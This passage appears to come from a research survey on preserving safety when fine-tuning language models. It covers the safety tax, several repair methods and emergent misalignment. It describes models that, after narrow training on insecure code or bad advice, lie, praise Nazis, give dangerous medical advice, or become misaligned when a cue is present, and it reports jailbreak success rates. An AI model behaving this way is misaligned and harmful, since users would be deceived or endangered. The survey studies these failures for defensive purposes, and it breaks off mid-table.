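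Repairing a model's safety can damage its reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax after a 2025 paper of that name. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) measured this loss for three safety datasets with long traces. The safety scores in the table come from AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and range from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. The distilled 7B model is a Qwen model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

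| Safety data | Distilled 7B: safety | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B: safety | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 46.3% | 0.73 | 74.2% |
| R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 39.6% | 0.75 | 60.1% |
| SafeChain | 0.37 | 42.6% | 0.49 | 67.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.76 | 46.9% | 0.78 | 74.7% |

Training Qwen3-8B on R2D-R1 lowered its competition maths score by 14 points and barely improved its safety. SafeChain made the same model less safe and worse at maths. STAR-1 improved safety with hardly any loss in reasoning, apart from a drop of 1.7 points on GPQA for the distilled model. The loss in reasoning therefore depends heavily on the data, and more examples don't necessarily help. Jia and colleagues describe R2D-R1 and SafeChain as relatively large, and they trained on each for only one pass because longer training hurt reasoning further.

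Even good data may suit only some models. STAR-1 raised the safety of the distilled 7B model by 0.39, but that of Granite-4.0-Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started out safer, so it had less to gain, but the distilled model still ended up safer. Jia and colleagues suggest that models derived from DeepSeek-R1 learn its style of reasoning more easily. As evidence, they report that the distilled model already gave the STAR-1 text higher probabilities than Granite did.

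### LoRA as a cheap remedy for the safety tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, blame the usual repair method, retraining all the weights. In a 14B reasoning model, they found that this changed most layers in many directions, with a stable rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) between about 40 and 100. Refusal seems to depend on very few directions, so most of these changes may disturb the model's reasoning without making it safer.

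They therefore used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning to train on harmful requests with plain refusals. Here LoRA learns the refusals rather than a customer's task, and its narrow updates protect the reasoning. LoRA made three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It also kept their maths, science and coding scores close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases, such as coding with the 14B model. The lowest possible rank, 1, gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning.

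Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, based on a simplified linear model, predicts that the damage to the original skill grows with the unnecessary rank and shrinks with the number of dimensions the skill occupies. If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 5, the four extra ranks would do 20 times as much damage to a skill with 20 dimensions as to one with 400. They also found that LoRA lost its advantage on an ordinary instruction-following model, which the theory predicts if that model's skills occupy fewer dimensions. The remedy may therefore be specific to reasoning models.

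The remedy needs no teacher to write safe reasoning, and refusals are easy to produce. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks. A dataset with only harmful requests also gives the model no examples of harmless requests that it should answer, so a provider would have to test for over-refusal separately.

### Restoring safety with a guard used only in training

Latif and colleagues tried to repair a reasoning model with far fewer prompts. Their method, ESPG, uses a judge to score the model's own responses. For a harmful request, the judge grades the final answer and the trace from 1 (a refusal or no real help) to 5 (complete help), and the reward is

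$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5 - g_{\text{answer}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5 - g_{\text{trace}}}{4}$$

A refusal with a completely harmful trace therefore earns 0.75. For a harmless request, the judge grades helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the reward is $(g_{\text{help}} - 1)/4$, which discourages over-refusal. A response with no final answer earns zero.

The guard in ESPG is a written instruction, unlike the classifiers called guard models elsewhere. It tells the model to assess each request, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. Without it, some prompts might produce only unsafe responses, and the training would have no better response to reward. ESPG omits the instruction from the final test because people who download an open model may not use it.

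To update the weights, ESPG makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes, scores their responses and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. This technique, called evolution strategies, needs no gradients. A second term pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\hat g_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the direction that improved the reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. Like Lisa's proximal term, the pull grows as the weights drift.

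Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. They tested it on 200 other harmful prompts, with eight responses to each. For comparison, they ran the same method without the pull, and also ran GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with 1,000 prompts.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
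| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Without the pull | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG removed about a third of the unsafe responses and answered only one fewer of the 200 maths problems correctly. Its unsafe rate ended close to that of Qwen2.5-3B, at 10.5%. The pull seems to matter, since the version without it was 3.8 points less safe and that version's improvement could be due to chance. These results don't show how much the guard contributed, because all three training runs used it.

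The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. The two methods used different prompts and different amounts of training, and each result comes from a single run. Latif and colleagues had also checked earlier versions on the same test prompts. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge in both training and testing, so ESPG may have partly learned that judge's preferences. They didn't use a proper test for over-refusal such as XSTest, so part of the gain may come from refusing too much.

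ESPG also needs more supervision than the 30 prompts suggest. It generated 90,000 responses over the full training run, compared with 19,200 for GRPO, and its rewards depended on the judge's grades. The method reduces the work of writing prompts and safe answers, but it relies on a much stronger model to judge safety repeatedly.

### Is this kind of supervision too demanding to scale?

Researchers in this literature often complain that teaching safe reasoning takes too much supervision. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AlphaAlign* that distillation depends on intensive supervision, or on complicated rewards based on handcrafted safety specifications, and that this limits how well it scales and generalizes. They support the claim with citations instead of measurements. The cited works include the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues and a study of whether refusals still hold when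 a request is in the past tense. Both are about how robust refusals are, and neither focuses on how much work the supervision takes.

STAR-1 has 1,000 examples written by a model, so "intensive" is a doubtful description of it. The results from R2D-R1, SafeChain and Granite suggest a different difficulty, which is that a teacher's data may not suit a given student. A developer may have to test several datasets to find one that improves safety without hurting reasoning. The complaint is more plausible for handcrafted specifications, which experts have to write and keep up to date, but *AlphaAlign* doesn't measure how much work this takes either.

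AlphaAlign shows that less detailed supervision can be enough. Each training prompt is labeled harmful or harmless. The model writes its own safety reasoning and then an answer, and a text match checks whether the answer is a refusal. The model is rewarded for refusing harmful prompts and penalized for refusing harmless ones. In fewer than 200 training steps, this cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak called PAIR from 67.7% to 4.6% on Qwen2.5-3B. Distilled safety reasoning cut it to 8.6%, but the model handled only 74.9% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones correctly, compared with 91.3% for AlphaAlign.

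Besides the labels, the full AlphaAlign method uses supervision from a reward model that scores helpfulness. It also didn't avoid the safety tax on every model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B but fell by 8.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, training on plain refusals stopped PAIR attacks just as well as AlphaAlign did, but caused more over-refusal.

Jia and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between imitation and rewards. They trained models on the STAR-1 prompts without the teacher's answers, using reinforcement learning and an existing public reward model to score the responses. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, the distilled 7B model scored 0.66 with reinforcement learning and 0.59 with supervised training on the teacher's answers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.58 with reinforcement learning and 0.51 with supervised training. On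 AttaQ, the advantage of reinforcement learning was only 0.02 to 0.03. Reasoning held up well, with AIME 2024 scores of 49.5% for the 7B model and 75.2% for Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on GPQA than after supervised training.

This supports the claim that rewards give steadier gains, since reinforcement learning also made Granite safer in most categories, where the teacher's answers had barely helped. But GRPO failed on VibeThinker-3B, so reinforcement learning doesn't work in every setup. The evidence is also limited to models of at most about 8 billion parameters, and neither safety benchmark penalizes over-refusal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's biases and gaps may affect the result. The reward model's developers trained it on preference data curated jointly by people and AI systems, so the method doesn't need a teacher's answers but still depends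 on earlier human judgments.

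## Harms that the safety data did not foresee

Most of the tests so far check whether the model refuses requests for malware, weapons or fraud. Fine-tuning can also produce misbehaviour that nobody requested and no safety dataset covers. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. It is therefore a good test of how broadly a constraint protects against harm.

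### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and gave no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model.

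Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The security holes alone therefore don't explain the result. It seems to depend on the assistant quietly harming someone who wanted ordinary help.

The best-known rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

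A model can develop this problem and still refuse dangerous requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. The models' harmful answers came mainly in response to harmless questions. A provider that tests only refusals could miss the problem, and a constraint that protects only refusals may not prevent it.

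### How far the finding holds

Training a model on bad advice often causes more misalignment than training it on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts outside those fields, between 26.8% and 34.5% of the answers were misaligned.

Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns fewer models. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one. The misalignment appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

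According to one study, emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. But the model-size threshold it reports probably applies only to training on insecure code, because much smaller models readily become misaligned when trained on bad advice. Stopping training early also requires testing each checkpoint for misalignment, so it still needs outside supervision.

It may be partly predictable which prompts misalignment spreads to. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts, then measured how far 822 other prompts lay from that average. Closer prompts drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used averages over small groups of prompts and reported results for the best layer, so distance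 probably predicts single answers less well. Still, a provider could in principle use distance to find the prompts most at risk and write safety examples for them.

Li and colleagues also rewrote training data in a different format, for instance turning medical advice into code, while keeping the content the same. This roughly halved the misalignment. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) attributes this partly to each explanation relying on different data, models and training methods.

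### Four defences against the same data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a provider can apply without knowing what is wrong with a customer's data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers, one of insecure code and the others of legal, medical and security advice. They then asked it general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence.

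One defence adds a KL penalty towards the reference model, computed on the customer's own examples. Another, LDIFS, comes from research on how models forget concepts during fine-tuning. It penalizes changes in the model's activations $h$ at every fifth layer, for every token:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0}\rVert^2$$

Interleaving mixes general data into the customer's data. In this case, the general data is 5% extra examples from the public dataset WildGuardMix. These examples are harmless requests with good answers, whereas Safe Instruct uses harmful prompts and refusals. The first version of the paper also tested Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. The latest version replaces Safe LoRA with persona vectors and inoculation prompting.

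The table averages the results over the four datasets. "Narrow fault" is the share of answers on the training data's topic that are misaligned. The last column gives accuracy on a harmless task, arithmetic in which the symbols have new meanings.

| Defence | What the provider supplies | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Narrow fault | New arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
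| KL penalty | Reference model | 1.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | Reference model | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned and unaligned weights | 10.8% | 3.3% | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| Interleaving | General examples with good answers | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 34.4% |

(The Safe LoRA and arithmetic results come from the first version, which used a weaker LDIFS penalty for the arithmetic.)

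Kaczér and colleagues want a defence to leave the narrow fault in place, because that shows the model can still learn from the customer's data. No provider wants to teach a model to give bad legal advice, so learning the fault is only a proxy for useful learning. The arithmetic task tests useful learning more directly.

The KL penalty and interleaving each prevented about 90% of the misalignment. Safe LoRA prevented less than half and also weakened the narrow fault. LDIFS had almost no effect, even when Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold. Its penalty was probably too weak to constrain the model at any of these settings, so the result is weak evidence about limits on activations in general. Lu and colleagues, for example, strongly protected refusals by holding a single final-layer activation in place.

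An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so a defence that makes a model give more incoherent answers can appear safer in these comparisons. This isn't a concern for the KL penalty, which nearly eliminated incoherent answers. Interleaving barely changed the average incoherence, but on the security data it rose from 19.4% to 26.1%.

### Why the KL penalty also blocks useful learning

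A KL penalty discourages any change in the model's outputs on the customer's data, so it doesn't require a list of harms. If broad misalignment is a side effect of what the model learns from those data, learning less from them should reduce it, including harms that nobody foresaw.

The penalty resists useful changes for the same reason. In the arithmetic task, a plus sign can mean multiplication, so the right answer to 4 + 2 is 8. Suppose the reference model gives "8" a probability of 0.01. Raising this to 0.99 lowers the task loss from 4.61 to 0.01 but raises the divergence from 0 to 4.50. If the penalty has a weight of 2, it adds 9.0 to the total loss, while the task loss falls by only 4.6, so the total is lower if the model doesn't learn the answer. The calculation would be the same if the unlikely token began a piece of bad medical advice.

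In the experiment, the model with the KL penalty learned none of the new arithmetic and scored the same as before training. The penalty's nominal weight was only 0.1, and at that weight the numbers in my example would favour learning.

 The penalty was therefore probably much stronger in practice, perhaps because the code adds up the divergence over all the tokens in an answer.

Weakening the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the right weight depends on the data and a provider can't easily tune it for every customer. On the legal data, a weight of 0.03 left 18.4% of general answers misaligned, compared with 25.3% without a defence. A weight of 0.3 removed nearly all the misalignment, but the narrow fault also fell from 22.7% to 0.6%. On insecure code, a weight of 0.03 removed most of the misalignment and left the narrow fault almost intact.

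The KL penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K maths problems, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, accuracy reached 87.7%, but with a weight of 1 it ended at 61.3%, below where it started. The penalty seems to do the most harm when the right answers are very unlikely under the reference model.

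### What general examples leave uncovered

Interleaving doesn't penalize change on the customer's data, so the model can learn the narrow fault as well as the new arithmetic. The added examples teach good behaviour in conversations like the ones they contain, but protect other conversations less.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because a cue from the training data triggers it.

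The effect was much larger with insecure code. Even when 90% of the fine-tuning examples were insecure code and 10% were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string.

Kaczér and colleagues measured the 2.2% for interleaving on ordinary questions, so it may miss misalignment that appears in response to a cue. A KL penalty might leave less for a cue to bring out, since it also weakens the narrow fault, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test one.

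Raising the amount of general data from 5% to 20% lowered misalignment in the 7B model from 2.2% to 1.2%, but it also raised the rate of incoherent answers from 18.5% to 29.6%. The latest version of the paper largely fixes this with Interleaving++, which uses a few deliberately misaligned models to help select examples and filters out refusals. With 20% extra data, misalignment fell to 0.5% and incoherence to 12.8%. Once the misaligned models exist, scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs.

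### When a later round drops the penalty

A KL penalty protects a model only while it is part of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used one to train a model with the narrow fault but not the broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report that this model fitted the training data less well than a broadly misaligned one, and that a little further training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned.

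Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found something similar without a penalty. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong examples. If the broadly misaligned solution usually fits such data best, training will tend towards it unless something prevents this.

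This matters for a model that goes through several rounds of fine-tuning. A provider may apply the penalty in the first round, but a customer who later trains the downloaded weights on similar data can unintentionally undo its effect. Later training on unrelated harmless data may not undo it, because the pull towards broad misalignment comes from the faulty data.

A provider that keeps the penalty in every round still has to choose a reference model. If it always uses the original aligned model, the penalty works against whatever earlier rounds taught. If it uses the model from the previous round, small changes can add up. For example, if the probability of "Sure" after a harmful request rises from 0.10 to 0.15, then to 0.20 and 0.25, over three rounds, the three divergences sum to about 0.03. A single jump from 0.10 to 0.25 gives 0.09, so resetting the reference each round cuts the total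 penalty for the same drift to about a third.

Realigning the model between rounds of fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect it either. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

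A large amount of good data does help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. With the Python cue, the model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which was about ten times the rate without the cue but far below the rate when they mixed the two kinds of data.

### Naming the bad trait

Instead of listing harmful requests, a provider can name a trait that the model shouldn't acquire, such as "evil". Persona-vector steering turns the name into a direction in the model's activations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of the trait and takes the difference between the model's average activations with and without it. During fine-tuning, it adds this vector $e$ to the activations at a chosen layer:

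$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

Steering a model towards evil during training can keep it good. If fitting the data requires a shift of 5 along $e$ and the steering already supplies 5, the weights don't have to change in that direction. The provider removes the vector after training, which also removes the shift.

Inoculation prompting does something similar by adding an instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples. The provider leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers in the examples, training on them is less likely to make the model behave badly in general.

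Kaczér and colleagues tested both methods. The first three columns of the table show results for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over the four faulty datasets. The last column shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after reinforcement learning on maths.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Narrow fault | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 7.7% | 44.4% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.8% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 87.7% |
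| Interleaving, 5% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 41.2% | 91.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 4.5% | 6.1% | 31.7% | 91.0% |

Persona vectors prevented the most misalignment, but with the same steering strength, the maths model trained with reinforcement learning ended far below its original score of 66.3%. This may be because the model has to find correct answers during reinforcement learning while the vector pushes it towards bad behaviour. On the Faroese questions, for which the model was trained with ordinary fine-tuning, steering raised the score from 40.7% to 48.9%. Kaczér and colleagues can't fully explain that gain.

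Weak steering can also be misleading. On insecure code, the lowest strength cut the 7B model's misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.7%, but 55% of its answers were then incoherent.

A named trait covers many requests at once, but the provider still has to choose the right trait. Li and colleagues found that the directions behind misalignment can differ between datasets. Removing the direction they had extracted from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. The "evil" vector worked on all four of Kaczér and colleagues' datasets, but other faults may need different vectors.

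Inoculation prompting can leave a model conditionally misaligned. The unwanted trait is rare by default, but *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brings it back. Dubiński and colleagues found that even innocent prompts can do this, such as one telling the model to be truth-seeking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another experiment, not on emergent misalignment, in which inoculation made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

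The problem shrinks when the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that instructed it to do so. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. Harmless variations of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment when the model had trained on its own answers.

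## Methods that need little or no outside supervision

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers made inoculation prompting safer without adding any information about what is safe. Other recent work aims to reduce the need for outside supervision further by changing only the training settings, repairing a model with a handful of safety examples, or having the model write or score its own safety data. These results are the best evidence that protecting safety doesn't require a lot of outside supervision.

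### Gentler training settings

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that poor training settings cause much of the damage usually blamed on harmless data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and how many batches contribute to each update. Lower learning rates and larger batches kept the model safer, and extra passes made up for the slower learning. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 16.0% with the default settings and 4.6% with the best ones.

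The often-quoted figure of about 5% comes from this one combination of model and dataset. The table gives attack success rates for other combinations and for a second method, weight averaging.

| Model and data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
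| Phi-3 (3B), Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

The Llama figures, at least, come from keyword matching, which counts a response as safe if it contains any of about 30 phrases. The list includes "illegal", "Hello!" and "OpenAI", so harmful instructions with a legal warning would count as safe. GPT-4o's grades still support the direction of the result. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5, the average for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with better settings and to 1.02 with weight averaging.

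Good settings require no safety data during training, but to find them, a provider has to run several fine-tuning jobs and test each model on harmful prompts. The provider therefore uses safety information to choose a model instead of to train it. Some jobs don't need this search. For example, plain fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Orca left Llama's attack success rate at 0%.

### Averaging the weights

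Weight averaging is meant to avoid the search. It keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights alongside ordinary training:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model after training step $t$, and the average starts at the aligned model. A larger $\eta$ makes the average change more slowly. When Kim and colleagues tested three values of $\eta$ on Dolly, attack success was 10.2% with 0.01, 2.7% with 0.25 and 0% with 0.4. But the highest value also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following, from 4.33 to 3.29.

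Their explanation is that the average retains the original model's knowledge of safety. The published formula can't do this, because with $\eta = 0.25$ the original weights make up a quarter of the average after one step and less than a millionth after ten, while one pass over Dolly takes about 900 steps. The average would be almost the same as the latest weights. Perhaps the code differs from the formula, for instance by mixing in the original weights at every step. The method would then pull the weights strongly towards the aligned model, much like Lisa's proximal term.

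The utility scores come from MT-Bench, which mostly tests skills that the chat model already had, so a model that fine-tuning had barely changed could still score well. With averaging, Llama scored 4.33 after fine-tuning on Dolly, close to the 4.46 from plain fine-tuning, but neither score measures how much the model learned from the customer's data. A harder task such as maths would be a better test.

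LoRA alone did nearly as well as averaging in the same experiments, with an attack success rate of 3.7% for Llama on Dolly. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the averaged Llama model still complied 37% of the time, Phi 49% and Qwen 71%. A projection method that used safety examples lowered Qwen's rate to 54%, so safety data still helped there.

### One safety example after training

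A provider can also let fine-tuning damage the model's safety and repair it afterwards. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety at One Shot* that a single safety example is enough for the repair, which consists of ten passes over that example. The example is apparently the same question about security checks, with the same refusal, that SPF uses to compute its safety gradient.

The example came from a search over 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written. The search looks for a selection $w$ that minimizes

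$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0} \parallel \pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*} \parallel \pi_{\theta(w)}\big) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original aligned model, $\theta^*$ the fine-tuned one and $\theta(w)$ the model after repair with the selected examples. The repaired model should behave like the original on harmful prompts and like the fine-tuned model on the customer's task. The last term keeps the search stable.

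The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K maths problems plus 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Attack success: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Maths: fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 97.0% | 17.3% | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 96.4% | 10.0% | 80.3% | 80.2% |

The repair also still worked when the harmful data included the same security question with a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B, the repair took about one minute of GPU time. STAR-DSS reached the same attack success rate of 0% but needed about two and a half extra hours. The method also repaired GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's interface required at least ten examples.

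Some examples work less well. When Zhang and colleagues repaired a Llama-2 model with an example about malware, the attack success rate was still 16.4%, and with an example about financial advice it was 15.2%. Three general examples brought the rate to between 0% and 0.3%. A provider can reuse a known example, but finding a good one for a new kind of harm would require harmful prompts and a way to score the results.

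### Why one example can be enough

The explanation is that a few directions make up most of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, a property SPF also relies on. The 20 strongest directions, out of thousands, account for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model, so the gradient is close to low-rank.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the directions from one example, $U$, with those from the whole safety set, $\bar U$:

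$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar U\rVert_F^2}{\min\big(\text{rank}(U),\ \text{rank}(\bar U)\big)}$$

This overlap is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the larger and 0 if the two are at right angles. For the general examples it was between 0.75 and 0.94, so training on one refusal pushes the weights in much the same directions as training on hundreds.

Part of the reason may be that most refusals begin with some version of "Sorry, I can't", whatever the request. The overlap would explain why a push towards refusal spreads to other prompts, but not whether the repaired model still refuses only the requests it should. All three models in the table complied with fewer harmful requests after the repair than before any fine-tuning, so the repair seems to add some refusal. Their scores on maths and general knowledge held steady, so they don't refuse everything, but the main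 tests don't include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

The paper also proves that the number of steps needed to bring the safety loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum $L^*$ is

$$t = O\!\left(r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L(\theta_0) - L^*}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the start of the repair, $r$ is the effective rank of the loss's curvature, $\ell$ bounds the curvature and $\mu$ measures how quickly the gradient grows away from the minimum. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a larger model needn't take longer to repair as long as these quantities stay similar. In experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes, which is consistent with this. The theorem covers only how fast the loss falls on the safety data, so it gives no guarantee about other prompts.

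### Ten examples, or fifty

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether safety could be restored after fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. The rate still rose from 0% to 59.6% for a Llama model trained on 10,000 additional refusals. But training on ten safety examples afterwards brought the rate to 0% in both model families, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

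The initial damage was probably so severe because of the training settings. The learning rate was 0.00005, which Kim and colleagues had found high enough to make a model diverge early. With LoRA, the rate for the ordinary Llama model was 2.4% after the same 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. Gentler training may therefore be enough protection only when there are few examples.

Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge of harm intact but disrupts its "routing", the later computation that turns this knowledge into a refusal. To test this, they started the models' answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one with 256.

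The test is not conclusive, because a model can finish a sentence that starts with "I'm sorry" as a refusal without detecting that the request is harmful. If the prefix also made the model refuse harmless requests, such as requests for cake recipes, the result would be little evidence that it can detect harm. The experiment didn't include harmless requests.

Another experiment copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. The researchers take this as evidence that the last layer causes the switch, but that layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage had occurred. Their measurements of the weights are better evidence. After fine-tuning, the probability of refusals became 11 times as sensitive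 to small changes in one part of the final layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

The repair doesn't necessarily make a model useful again. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered the heavily aligned Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.1% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The repair raised it only to 28.1% and reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 66.5% to 55.8%. When the model was fine-tuned with LoRA instead, the repair changed both scores by less than half a point.

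These two methods restore refusals, but they don't constrain the fine-tuning itself. The provider has to repair every model or find out which ones need it, and a customer who trains the repaired weights again can lose the protection. The single safety anchor needs just as little data and does act during training. Teaching the model to decline requests also leaves a gap, because emergent misalignment shows up mostly in answers to harmless questions, which the model shouldn't decline.

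### ThinkSafe: safety data in the model's own words

Reasoning models usually learn safe reasoning from a stronger teacher, which can lower their scores on maths and science. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teacher with the model itself. A frozen copy of the model writes its reasoning and an answer for harmful and harmless prompts from the SafeChain dataset. The researchers add an instruction to the harmful prompts only, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.

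Llama Guard 3 then discards any response it classifies as unsafe, and the model trains on the rest with LoRA. The training prompts omit the instruction, so the model learns to respond the same way without it.

The table compares ThinkSafe with training on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 examples from a teacher. The safety score averages three rates of harmful responses and one rate of over-refusal, so lower is better. The reasoning score averages results on four maths and science tests.

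| Model | Safety: initial | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: initial | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
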